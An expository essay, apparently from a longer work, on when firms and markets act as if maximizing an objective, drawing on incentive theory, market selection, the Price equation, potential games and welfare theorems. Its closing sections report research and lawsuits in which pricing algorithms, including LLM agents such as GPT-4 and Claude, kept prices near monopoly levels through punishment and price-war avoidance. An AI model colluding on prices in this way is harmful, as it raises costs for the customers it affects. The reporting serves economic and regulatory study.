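*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed how rewarding one task can take all of an employee's effort away from another. For example, suppose an employee of Tarn sells advertisements and also checks that they are honest. Tarn can measure the sales but not how carefully the employee checks. The employee works 40 hours a week and finds an hour of either task equally tiring. On a fixed salary, they are willing to split the week however their manager asks, say 20 hours for each.

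Tarn then introduces a commission that works out to $10 for each hour of selling. The 20-hour split now earns the employee an extra $200 a week. Moving an hour from checking to selling would add $10 and be no more tiring, and the same is true of each further hour, so the employee's best plan is to sell for all 40 hours and earn an extra $400.

To state this generally, let t₁ be the hours of selling, t₂ the hours of checking, α the commission per hour, and C the cost to the employee of their total effort, in dollars. The employee chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

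salary + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂).

If t₂ is above zero, the employee can earn more by moving some of that time from checking to selling, while total effort and C stay the same. The employee's best plan therefore includes no checking. This holds for any commission above zero, so ten cents an hour would have the same effect on checking as $10.

The commission does make the employee work more, if they are free to choose their hours. Suppose that C is (t₁ + t₂ − 40)², so that they would work 40 hours for the salary alone. They will then add hours until one more costs them as much as it earns:

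2(t₁ − 40) = 10, so t₁ = 45.

Tarn gets 45 hours of selling instead of 20, and no checking. If the work is worth 100√(t₁t₂) dollars to Tarn, its value falls from $2,000 a week to nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract of the kind they consider pays a fixed wage with no commission. The employee will do both tasks only if an hour of each earns the same. Because Tarn can't measure checking, it can't pay for it, so it shouldn't pay a commission for selling either.

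Checking disappears entirely only if the two tasks are perfect substitutes. Suppose the employee dislikes monotony, which adds (t₁ − t₂)²/4 to the cost. With the same $10 commission, they will spend 26.25 hours selling and 16.25 hours checking, so checking falls by less than a fifth. If doing one task made the other easier, rewarding sales could increase checking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. The case shows that one teacher went to great lengths to raise a score, but not that the teacher neglected other teaching. Fast-food restaurants are more useful evidence. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the company at most 10% of sales and kept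 everything else, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically got no bonus for sales or profit. If the companies had only wanted people to work harder, they should have paid their own managers bonuses too. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager on a sales bonus might let the restaurant run down. The pattern fits their model, although other differences between the two arrangements could also help explain it.

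Pay plans are therefore a poor guide to what a company wants. The model implies that a company might pay nothing extra for honest advertisements or for sales because it cares about both, but an outsider who saw Tarn's pay plan might conclude that it cares about neither. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. A company that followed this advice would have a sales department rewarded for revenue and a checking department on fixed salaries. The two would often quarrel, and they could look like a coalition with no common aim, even though a single owner with one objective had designed both jobs.

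Staff respond to more than pay. Tarn's engineers earn a bonus when more people open the app, so under the model, they should put no effort into advertising revenue. Yet they demoted the rain recordings after the sales director complained. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employers often rely on rules and restrictions where they can't measure performance, and an instruction from a director can have a similar effect.

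### Choosing a description for each decision

"Tarn maximizes revenue" should predict decisions best when the same people make them often, see the financial results quickly and can easily try something else. Advertising prices fit these conditions well. The claim may also predict whether Tarn will accept a generous offer for the whole company, if its shareholders care mainly about money and the board has to answer to them. The targets engineers have just missed and the proposals they already have are more useful for predicting which feature they will build next. The best guide to how employees divide their time is what their pay and their managers reward. When a decision has no clear measure of success and the people involved keep changing, the timing of the decision and who is present may predict the outcome better than any objective.

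These descriptions give different forecasts for the board's resolution to promote the lectures. If Tarn maximizes revenue, its staff will find a way to demote them again as soon as they learn what the lectures cost. If revenue is only a target the staff have to reach, the lectures will stay promoted through good quarters and be demoted after a bad one. The two forecasts would be hard to tell apart if competition kept Tarn from ever having a good quarter.

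## Whether competition leaves only profit-maximizing firms

Competition could leave only profit-maximizing firms. If rival platforms kept undercutting Tarn's advertising rates, the least profit it needed to stay in business might also be the most it could earn, and its engineers could never settle for a proposal that was merely good enough. Some economists go further and argue that what people at a company want hardly matters, because companies that fail to maximize profit will disappear and the survivors will behave as if profit were their only goal.

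### Two versions of the argument

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that travelers will keep moving only on that road, although none of them chose it for its gasoline. If the stations moved to another road, the traffic would shift there even though no driver had switched roads.

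Industries can change in the same way. Suppose wages rise and every manager tells a researcher that their company has not adjusted its workforce. Companies that happen to use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the industry ends up with fewer workers per machine, just as it would if every company had recalculated.

In Alchian's account, a company can survive by making a positive profit, even if it could have made more. It has to do better than its actual competitors, which could all be far from the best possible. Companies also copy whatever successful rivals seem to have in common, and a poor copy sometimes turns out better than the original. But Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead a company to the maximum profit, because it may have to accept lower profits before it can reach higher ones, like a nearsighted grasshopper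 that has climbed one rock in a mound and has to go down before it can climb a taller one.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes him as saying that natural selection "helps to validate" the hypothesis that firms maximize profit. He argued that a business that behaves as a maximizer would, for whatever reason, gains the resources to expand, while one that doesn't loses resources and needs outside money to survive. Stephen Enke had argued in 1951 that where competition is intense enough, the most successful firm will be a maximizer, but this requires at least one maximizer to be among the competitors.

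The two versions support different claims about who has the objective. Suppose ten video platforms show 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 advertisements an hour, and each never changes its number. Advertising prices fall, and the platforms that show fewer than eight run out of money. The average rises from 11 advertisements an hour to 14. None of the platforms responded to the lower prices, although someone who saw only the averages would think they had. Changing the price that one platform faces would affect only how long it lasts. So selection can make "the industry seeks profit" a good prediction even though "this platform seeks profit" remains a bad one.

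### How maximizing profit can ruin a firm

Dutta and Radner (1999) reached the opposite conclusion from Friedman in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. In their model, firms that maximize profit are the least likely to survive.

In Dutta and Radner's model, each firm has a stock of capital. Its earnings, which are partly random, add to the stock or reduce it, and the firm fails if the stock reaches zero. Profit means the total amount that the owners can expect to withdraw, with later withdrawals counting for less. Dutta and Radner define profit by withdrawals because a firm that maximized its earnings would never pay its owners anything.

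An extra dollar in reserve makes a firm less likely to fail, but it helps less as the reserve grows, and the owners have to wait for their money. At some critical level, another dollar is worth no more to the owners inside the firm than paid out. A profit maximizer therefore keeps all its earnings until its reserve reaches that level, then pays out any excess. The reserve never exceeds that level, and a run of losses will eventually use it up.

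A simple random walk shows the difference. Suppose that a firm gains one unit of capital in each period with probability 0.55 and loses one with probability 0.45, and that it starts with 10 units. If it keeps everything, let r be the probability that its capital ever falls to one unit below its present level. The firm can lose that unit immediately, or it can gain one first and then fall by two:

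r = 0.45 + 0.55r².

The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818. The smaller one is correct because the firm gains more often than it loses. To fail, the firm has to fall by one unit ten times, which has probability

(0.45/0.55)^10 ≈ 0.13.

It therefore has an 87% chance of surviving forever.

Now suppose the firm pays out everything above 10 units. Ten losses in a row are then always enough to make it fail, and the probability of that is 0.45^10, or about 1 in 2,900. The firm runs at least that risk in every ten periods for as long as it exists, so it is certain to fail eventually, after about 254 periods on average.

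If the owners value money 0.65% less for each period they have to wait, the best critical level is 10, and the firm is worth 14.9 units to them. A firm that kept everything forever would be worth nothing to its owners, however long it lasted. A firm between these extremes might pay out nine of every ten units it gains above the critical level and keep the tenth, which raises the level by one. A firm that keeps everything has to climb from each level to the next only once, but this firm has to do it ten times, so its chance of surviving forever is 0.87^10, or about 24% when calculated from the unrounded figure. It is worth 14.5 units to its owners, less than 3% below the maximum.

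Investors might still fund only profit-maximizing firms. Dutta and Radner reply that some firms are more productive than others, and that the least productive firm that gets funding sets the return investors can demand. If that return is 1.4 units of value per unit invested, investors who put in 10 units can demand 14, so they will accept either 14.9 or 14.5.

Finally, suppose one firm of each kind starts every period. The number of maximizers levels off at about 254, because each lasts 254 periods on average. The number of firms that will never fail grows by about 0.24 a period without limit, so the maximizers' share of all firms shrinks toward zero.

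### Assumptions and the threat of takeover

In this example, the firms that never fail take about 1,080 periods to outnumber the maximizers, or 270 years if each period is three months. Counting firms can mislead, because in another model that Dutta and Radner mention, firms that aim to survive become the majority while a few profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. A maximizer that fails has not necessarily made a mistake, since no other policy would have given its owners higher expected withdrawals, even accounting for the risk of failure.

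The result also depends on the model's assumptions about firms and investors. No investment is completely safe, and returns diminish as a firm grows. Investors do not mind risk, and they all discount the future at the same rate. The most productive firms must be hard, or at least slow, to copy. If anyone could copy them instantly and without limit, investors would never fund a firm that did not maximize profit. A firm in the basic model also cannot raise new money when it runs out. Dutta and Radner argue that allowing rescues would change little, because if each rescue costs more than the last, the owners will eventually let the firm fail.

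Takeovers are a more serious problem. Someone could buy a firm with a large reserve, pay themselves the excess, and run what was left to maximize profit. Dutta and Radner concede that this matters and say the outcome depends on the cost of a takeover. A high cost would protect the firm, and a moderate one might limit its reserve without eliminating it.

In the random-walk example, the risk of a takeover rises as the firm grows. At the start, a buyer could gain only 0.4 units by switching to the maximizing policy. Once the firm had 20 units and a critical level of 20, its owners would value it at about 17.2. A buyer could pay out 10 units and keep a firm worth 14.9, for a total of 24.9, which is about 7.7 more than the owners' valuation. The growing reserve that helps the firm survive also makes it a more attractive target. The result is therefore most convincing for firms that nobody can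 take over, such as a company whose founder controls most of the votes.

### When efficient firms lose

Israel Kirzner raised a different objection in 1962. As HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* recounts, he pointed out that prices depend on what firms do. A firm that is unprofitable at today's prices may be profitable at the prices that result from its rivals' choices.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) analyzes Friedman's claim in an economy without chance events, where firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. The claim partly holds there. If two owners are equally patient and have the same technology, one who maximizes profit will drive out one who repeatedly does worse. But if the profit maximizer is less patient and spends more of the earnings, the other owner can win.

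Even when every owner is equally patient, selection can favor the wrong firms. In one example, four firms make two goods from the same input.

| Firm | Units of good x per unit of input | Units of good y per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firms 3 and 4 are wasteful. Giving 90% of a unit of input to firm 1 and 10% to firm 2 would produce 0.905 of x and 0.19 of y, which is more of both goods than firm 3 can make. If consumers can easily substitute one good for the other, firms 3 and 4 disappear. But if people want the goods together, like left and right shoes, a small surplus of x makes its price collapse. Firm 1 then loses money and shrinks, x becomes scarce, and firm 1 recovers. When the need for both goods was strong enough in the simulations, these swings eliminated firms 1 and 2 and left only the wasteful firms.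 Firms 3 and 4 probably survived because they make a more even mix of the two goods, so the swings hurt them less. Swings can shrink a firm even when its percentage gains are larger than its losses. For example, a firm that loses half its capital and then gains 80% is left with 90% of what it had.

In the simulations, a newcomer with firm 1's technology lost its money even if it started with a third of all the capital. But if firms 1 and 2 merged, their common owner would divide capital between them correctly and drive the wasteful firms out. Which firms survive therefore depends on which businesses share an owner, as well as on how well each is run.

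Outside investors could in principle prevent such waste by moving money to the right firms. Blume and Easley show that this works immediately if all investors forecast correctly, but then the bad firms never receive money, so no firm has to fail. In another example, one investor always puts 12.5% of their wealth into an inferior technology, and a second always expects the prices that would prevail if everyone were rational. The second investor takes over the whole market only if they start with more than about 99.9% of the wealth, because their expectations are wrong as long as the first investor has enough money to affect prices.

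### Selection among companies and inside them

So far, each firm has had a fixed policy, as if it were a single organism. Biologists have studied what happens when competition also takes place inside the competing groups, and their main tool is an equation that George Price published in the 1970s. Let z be the share of a group's members who have some trait, and let w be how much the group grows relative to the average. In the form that *The Price Equation Program* gives,

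change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The first term is the covariance between the trait and growth, which is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster. The second is the average change in the trait within groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more.

As an example, take two companies that have 100 salespeople each. In the first, 80% share useful leads with their colleagues, and in the second, 40% do. Sharing helps the company, so the first grows to 120 salespeople and the second shrinks to 80. The first term is

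(1.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4)/2 − 0.6 = 0.04.

But salespeople who keep their leads to themselves look more successful and win the promotions, and others copy them. The share who pass on leads falls by 10 percentage points in the first company and 5 in the second, so the second term is

(1.2 × (−0.10) + 0.8 × (−0.05))/2 = −0.08.

The overall share falls from 60% to 56%, even though the company with more sharing grew at the other's expense. If promotions had not rewarded secrecy, the share would have risen to 64%.

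The traits that spread will reliably serve the group's success only if the second term does not counteract the first. *The purpose of adaptation* gives an exact version of this condition for natural selection: average group fitness rises by the full genetic variance in group fitness if and only if there is no selection within groups. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) examined when a biologist can treat a group as one agent that maximizes its own fitness. They found that selection among groups can produce such a group only in special circumstances, such as when all the members are clones. They also denied that policing, in which members suppress one another's selfish behavior, is an adaptation of the group. Twyman and Gardner (2026) extended the approach to groups in which only some members reproduce, such as insect colonies. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018),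 Samir Okasha calls the general requirement "unity of purpose": something can count as an agent with a goal only if its parts do not work toward conflicting ends.

Most companies fall well short of this standard because their employees compete for pay and promotion and can leave. A company can move closer by rewarding people for what their group achieves. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* cites professional organizations, team sports and animal husbandry as evidence that selecting whole groups encourages cooperation within them.

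Unlike organisms, companies also rarely have offspring that inherit their habits, and they can merge, buy one another or quickly change their habits. Alchian treats imitation as the substitute for heredity. The Price equation still applies, since it needs only groups that grow at different rates, and *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* uses it for groups that grow when their payoffs are above average. But for companies, the equation's second term, which measures change within each group, also includes everything they learn. That term can be positive, and competition may work mainly by making managers pay attention, with few companies ever closing.

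### What surviving firms do

Field studies have found surviving organizations that regularly pass up large gains. David Romer's *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006) studied professional football teams, which compete fiercely and have an unusually clear objective. On fourth down, a team can kick the ball or use its last attempt to gain the yards it needs. Romer estimated the value of each choice from play-by-play records and found that teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for the yards was better on average. Selection is weak here, though, because a team that loses every year keeps its place in the league.

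Retail chains forgo profit even though they can go bankrupt. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, despite large differences in customers and local competition. They estimated that the median chain earns $16 million a year less than it would by setting the most profitable price in each store. Some of this may be deliberate, since managers worry about the chain's image. It is also consistent with weak competitive pressure, because uniform pricing puts a chain at little disadvantage if its rivals do the same.

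In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues report an experiment on large textile firms in India. They gave randomly chosen plants free advice on practices such as recording defects and tracking inventory, while control plants received only a brief diagnosis. Productivity in the advised plants rose by 17% in the first year. Competition had not forced the firms to adopt these practices earlier, and many owners either did not know about the practices or doubted they would be profitable.

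*Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference competition makes, which none of these studies was designed to do. It covered 4,170 American car dealers who sold one manufacturer's vehicles between 2017 and 2019. Each year, a dealer could choose between two bonus contracts or decline both. In 2017, for example, one contract cost $40,000, and the other cost $20,000 but paid a smaller bonus for each car. The researchers used each dealer's actual sales to calculate what every option would have paid.

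Participating dealers chose a less profitable option 20% of the time, at an average cost of $18,453 a year. Some were unlucky, since they had to choose before they knew their sales, but bad luck cannot explain the larger errors. To justify the choice, the typical dealer who lost $50,000 to $60,000 by choosing the smaller bonuses would have had to expect sales to fall by more than 27%, which happened in under 5% of cases. In the last two years, the more expensive contract doubled both the fee and the bonuses, so a dealer who expected to profit from the cheaper contract should have preferred the more expensive one, unless averse to risk.

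Dealers facing more competition were less likely to pick the wrong contract. In markets where the largest dealer had about 4% of sales, 11.6% did so, compared with 22.9% where the largest had nearly 72%. Individual dealers also tended to improve when competition around them increased, although this result was statistically significant for only two of the four measures of competition. Huffman and colleagues estimate that even under perfect competition, 16% of choices would still be mistakes.

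The estimated effect of competition hardly changed when Huffman and colleagues left out the 461 dealers that closed during the study. The improvement therefore came mainly from dealers that changed their own decisions, which corresponds to the second term of the Price equation. Huffman and colleagues note that an earlier study of ready-mix concrete also found that competition raised productivity through changes within firms. Their three-year study is too short to rule out selection over decades, but it shows that competition can change what a company does without putting it out of business.

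Dealers were also more likely to choose the more profitable option when more money was at stake. Those who could gain $100,000 or more from the larger bonuses almost always chose them. When the smaller bonuses would have earned dealers about $20,000 more, roughly half still chose the larger ones. If Tarn is similar, the assumption that it maximizes profit should predict its choice between two large advertising contracts much better than its treatment of a lecture series that costs it a few thousand dollars a year.

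## When a whole market behaves as if it maximized something

Unlike Tarn, a market has no board or managers who might give it an objective. Some systems with no common aim still optimize a function that an observer can write down exactly, even though nobody in the system cares about it.

### Two roads into a city

Suppose commuters can take either of two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do and an hour if they all do. As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow one is faster, so drivers keep switching until everyone is on the narrow road and the trip takes an hour.

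The average travel time is

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is lowest at an even split, when it is 0.75 hours. The drivers end up at 1 hour, as if the narrow road had never existed. But their switching does minimize another function:

P = x²/2 + (1 − x).

The slope of P is x − 1, which is the time on the narrow road minus the time on the wide one, so any switch that saves a driver time lowers P. It falls from 0.625 at an even split to its minimum of 0.5 when everyone takes the narrow road. Neither the commuters nor the city has any reason to care about P, which undercounts the time drivers spend on the narrow road. If drivers joined that road one by one and each recorded how long it took at that moment, the times would add up to x²/2. This is half the real total because it leaves out the delay that later drivers cause to earlier ones.

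Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition in 1996. A game has a potential Φ if, whenever one player i switches from action a to action b while the others keep doing s,

uᵢ(b, s) − uᵢ(a, s) = Φ(b, s) − Φ(a, s),

where uᵢ is that player's payoff. The same Φ has to work for every player. If a player gains 3 by switching, Φ rises by 3, so self-interested changes always push it upward. With finitely many players and actions, the changes have to stop eventually, at a Nash equilibrium. For the roads, Φ is −P, because drivers want less travel time. Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, extends the idea to very large populations like this one, building on work that Martin Beckmann and colleagues published in 1956.

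P also predicts how the network responds to changes, as an effective objective should. If the city improves the wide road so that it takes 0.8 hours, P becomes x²/2 + 0.8(1 − x), which is lowest at x = 0.8, and drivers do settle there.

It can also improve while every driver's trip gets longer. Suppose a city has two routes, each made up of a narrow stretch and a wide stretch of the same kinds as before. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. Drivers split evenly, and the trip takes 1.5 hours. The city then builds a bridge, which takes no time to cross, from the end of the first narrow stretch to the start of the other. Everyone now uses both narrow stretches, and the trip takes two hours, but the potential function has improved from 1.25 to 1. Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968.

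A toll can make the two functions the same. If drivers on the original narrow road pay a toll that they dislike as much as x hours of driving, using the road is as bad for them as 2x hours of driving. Though each driver is as selfish as before, the function they minimize becomes x² + (1 − x), which is the average travel time, and they split evenly between the roads.

### Why most games have no potential

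Suppose Tarn and a larger rival each choose between lectures and music for their home pages. The rival does best by copying Tarn, and Tarn does best by being different. If both show lectures, Tarn switches to music and the rival follows. Tarn then switches back to lectures and the rival follows again, so both show lectures as they did at the start. A potential would have to rise with each of the four switches and still end at its original value, which is impossible.

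Sandholm's *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (2009) gives an exact condition for a two-player game to have a potential. Each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on that player's choice, a part that depends only on the other's choice, and a part that depends on the combination. The game has a potential if and only if the third part is the same for both players. Commuters meet the general version of this condition because each driver delays the others as much as they delay that driver. Tarn and its rival do not meet the condition, because a combination that suits one hurts the other.

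A weaker kind of potential only has to rise whenever the player who moves gains, by any amount. But if two players have two actions each and their payoffs are random, there is a one in eight chance that moves that benefit the player making them form a cycle, which rules out even this weaker potential. With ten actions each, the table of outcomes divides into 25 separate two-by-two games. The chance that none of them has a cycle is (7/8)^25, so the full game has a potential less than 4% of the time. Real payoffs are not random, but there is no general reason to expect a potential.

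### What a competitive market maximizes

According to the first welfare theorem, a more famous result about selfish choices in markets, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other feasible distribution of goods would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The theorem assumes that everyone takes prices as given, that people always want more of something, and that a market exists for everything they care about. Commuting doesn't meet the last assumption, because commuters don't pay for the delay they cause others.

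The proof is short if we ignore production. Suppose another distribution would make Dana better off and nobody worse off. Dana could not have afforded the new bundle, or Dana would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as the one they chose, since otherwise they could have bought it and spent the leftover money on something even better. So the new distribution costs more than everyone's wealth combined. But it contains only the goods people already owned, whose total value equals that wealth, so no such distribution exists.

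Efficiency is not yet an objective, because giving everything to one person would also be efficient. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 which efficient outcome the market reaches. If each person's utility is a concave function, meaning roughly that extra goods matter less the more one has, a competitive equilibrium maximizes

λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

over all feasible distributions. The weight λᵢ is 1 divided by the extra utility that person i would get from another dollar.

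Suppose Dana owns 30 loaves of bread, Eli owns 30 bottles of wine, and each has utility log(loaves) + log(bottles). Both spend half their wealth on each good, so a loaf and a bottle have the same price. Each person ends up with 15 loaves and 15 bottles. This outcome maximizes the sum of their utilities, with Dana and Eli weighted equally. Now suppose a court awards Dana 18 of Eli's bottles before trading begins. Dana then has 80% of the wealth and ends up with 24 of each good, while Eli gets 6 of each. This outcome maximizes a weighted sum in which Dana's utility counts four times as much as Eli's.

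An optimizer with fixed, equal weights would have reached 15 and 15 regardless of who owned the bottles at the start. The weights can also shift without any transfer. If both people come to like bread more and spend three-quarters of their wealth on it, the price of bread rises, and Dana, who owns it all, again has a larger weight than Eli. So Negishi's function describes the market's current equilibrium, but finding the weights after a change usually requires working out the new equilibrium first.

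The weights also have little to do with fairness. Because of how Negishi defined them, another dollar adds the same amount to the weighted sum whether a rich or a poor person receives it. If we treated this sum as the market's goal, a small transfer from the rich to the poor would seem to achieve nothing.

### One imaginary consumer

Economists often model all the consumers in a market as a single "representative" consumer with fixed preferences. Whether such a consumer exists depends on how people's tastes and incomes differ. Suppose Dana starts with the bread and Eli with the wine. Dana eats three loaves with every bottle, while Eli drinks three bottles with every loaf.

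| | Dana wants | Eli wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread $3, wine $1 | 27 loaves, 9 bottles | 5 loaves, 15 bottles | 32 loaves, 24 bottles |
| Bread $1, wine $3 | 15 loaves, 5 bottles | 9 loaves, 27 bottles | 24 loaves, 32 bottles |

Each total costs $120 at the prices under which it was chosen, when the other total would have cost only $104. A single rational consumer who chose 32 loaves and 24 bottles in the first case must have preferred them to the cheaper alternative, but in the second case must have preferred the opposite. No fixed preferences fit both choices, even though Dana and Eli are each consistent. The conflict arises because expensive bread makes Dana richer, and Dana likes bread.

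This market is not an optimizer either. It is in equilibrium when bread and wine cost the same. But if bread becomes slightly more expensive than wine, people want more than the 30 loaves that exist. If sellers respond to shortages by raising prices, bread becomes even more expensive, and the market moves further from equilibrium.

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s that the combined behavior of rational consumers can take almost any form. Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount that people want to have minus the amount they own. If a formula for total excess demand varies continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices, and makes the total value of purchases equal the total value of sales, then one can invent a group of rational consumers, as many as there are goods, whose combined behavior follows it as long as no price gets too close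 to zero. We can therefore infer very little about the market as a whole from the rationality of individuals. We can infer more if we also know how income is distributed. For example, Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that total demand for a good falls as its price rises if people have the same tastes, their incomes don't depend on prices, and higher incomes are always rarer than lower ones.

In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman argued that economists had no good justification for representing a market's many consumers as a single imaginary one. Even if this consumer's choices match the market's current totals, it may respond to a new policy differently from the people it represents. It can also prefer one of two situations when every real person prefers the other, which makes it a poor guide to whether a policy would benefit anyone.

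The economist W. M. Gorman had found when the shortcut works. Each person's highest attainable utility, given prices p and their wealth w, must have the form

aᵢ(p) + b(p)w,

where a can differ between people but b cannot. In other words, at any given prices everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way, so it makes no difference to total demand who gets it. Dana and Eli met this condition when each spent half their wealth on bread. That is why the court's award left prices and totals unchanged, and a representative consumer would have predicted both correctly while missing that Eli now had only 6 of each good. They fail it in the table. Real households generally fail it too, since a poor family usually spends more of an extra dollar on food than a rich one does.

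### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Sellers can also behave as if they shared an objective, in this case their joint profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave an early demonstration with two simulated firms, each run by a simple reinforcement learning program. The program keeps a table of estimates, Q, of how much long-run profit each of 15 prices would bring after each pair of prices in the previous period. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. After earning a profit of π, it updates the entry for the price it charged:

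new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (π + δ × highest Q next period).

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. The coded objective is the firm's own profit. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

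which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the firms maximize joint profit. Δ came out between 0.7 and 0.9. If one firm cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. The high prices mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they could not punish anyone, and when they reduced δ to 0.35. "The market maximizes joint profit" was therefore a good prediction only while each program had a selfish reason to go along with it. Learning was also slow, and typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

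High prices can come from a mistake instead. Suppose two sellers have no costs and each sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If each maximizes its own profit given the other's price, both charge 3.33. Joint profit is highest if both charge 5. Now suppose each seller's software leaves out the rival's price when it estimates demand. If the two prices have always moved together, past sales follow the formula 10 − p, and the software calculates that the best price is 5. Both sellers then charge what a monopolist would, though neither has a strategy for coordinating. Calvano and colleagues mention a "collusion by mistake" of this kind. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) also traces high prices to learning from a wrong model of demand, and includes a test based on American apartment rentals.

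An intervention can distinguish the two cases. Forcing one of these sellers to cut its price to 3.75 raises its profit from 25 to about 28, and the other seller has no strategy for punishing the cut, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs would have responded with a price war.

The first evidence from a real market came from German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. It found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose only if both adopted the software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, puts that rise at 28% and reports no change in prices at stations without a local competitor. Software that merely estimated demand better should have helped those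 stations too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

### Language models as sellers

Large language models need far less time than the programs of 2020. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit and had them set prices for 300 periods. Prices rose above the competitive level, and rose furthest, with profits close to a monopoly's, when the instructions repeated the importance of profit instead of mentioning that lower prices usually sell more. The researchers also reset some runs and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more, which is good evidence that plans to avoid price wars helped keep prices up. Fish and colleagues found that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

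Whether prices stay high depends on how sellers use a language model as well as on what they tell it to do. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most of the conventional learning programs they tested charged close to cost. Language models that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Models that received summaries and chose a mixture of prices every 25 periods moved toward competitive prices.

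Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies. Each seller earns 0.08 per period under ordinary competition and 0.20 if all four charge the monopoly price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold the monopoly price of 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves them with 0.08 each. Despite this incentive to undercut, four copies of Claude reached a Δ of 0.79, and four copies of Gemini reached 0.72. DeepSeek reached only 0.24. GPT gained nothing, because its prices rose so far above the monopoly level that customers left.

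When Lee mixed the models, no market with two GPT sellers settled. Gemini tended to pull prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. So "these sellers maximize joint profit" fits only some combinations of models, and it can't be used to predict how the profit is divided. Lee kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

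People can undo coordination between pricing algorithms. In an experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Many did, but prices fell in later rounds as people overrode the algorithm or undercut sellers who relied on it. Coordination also doesn't always hurt customers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers that also compete in auctions for advertising. If their programs learn to keep bids low, the sellers' costs fall and prices can fall too. In the paper's sales data, markets where more sellers seemed to use algorithms had lower prices when searching was hard for customers and higher prices when it was easy.

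### Competitors that share a program

Competitors who all use the same company's software may not need to learn to coordinate. The U.S. government sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, because the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. Under a settlement the Justice Department filed in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to set current rents, train its models only on confidential data at least a year old, and remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. A court approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

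In June 2026, California drivers sued gas station operators that use pricing software from Kalibrate. According to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026), the drivers allege that one of Kalibrate's tools helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices at about the same time. They also say that Kalibrate warns its customers that undercutting competitors would start a "downward spiral." According to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026), the drivers claim that the software added up to 22 cents to the price of a gallon of gasoline. No court has yet tested these claims.

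If the allegations are right, these stations behave like one seller because they let the same program set their prices. Removing the shared data should then make them compete again. That remedy would have much less effect in a market like those Calvano and Fish simulated, where each seller had its own program and saw only past prices and its own sales.

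## How ranking code, metrics and experiments shape what a platform pursues

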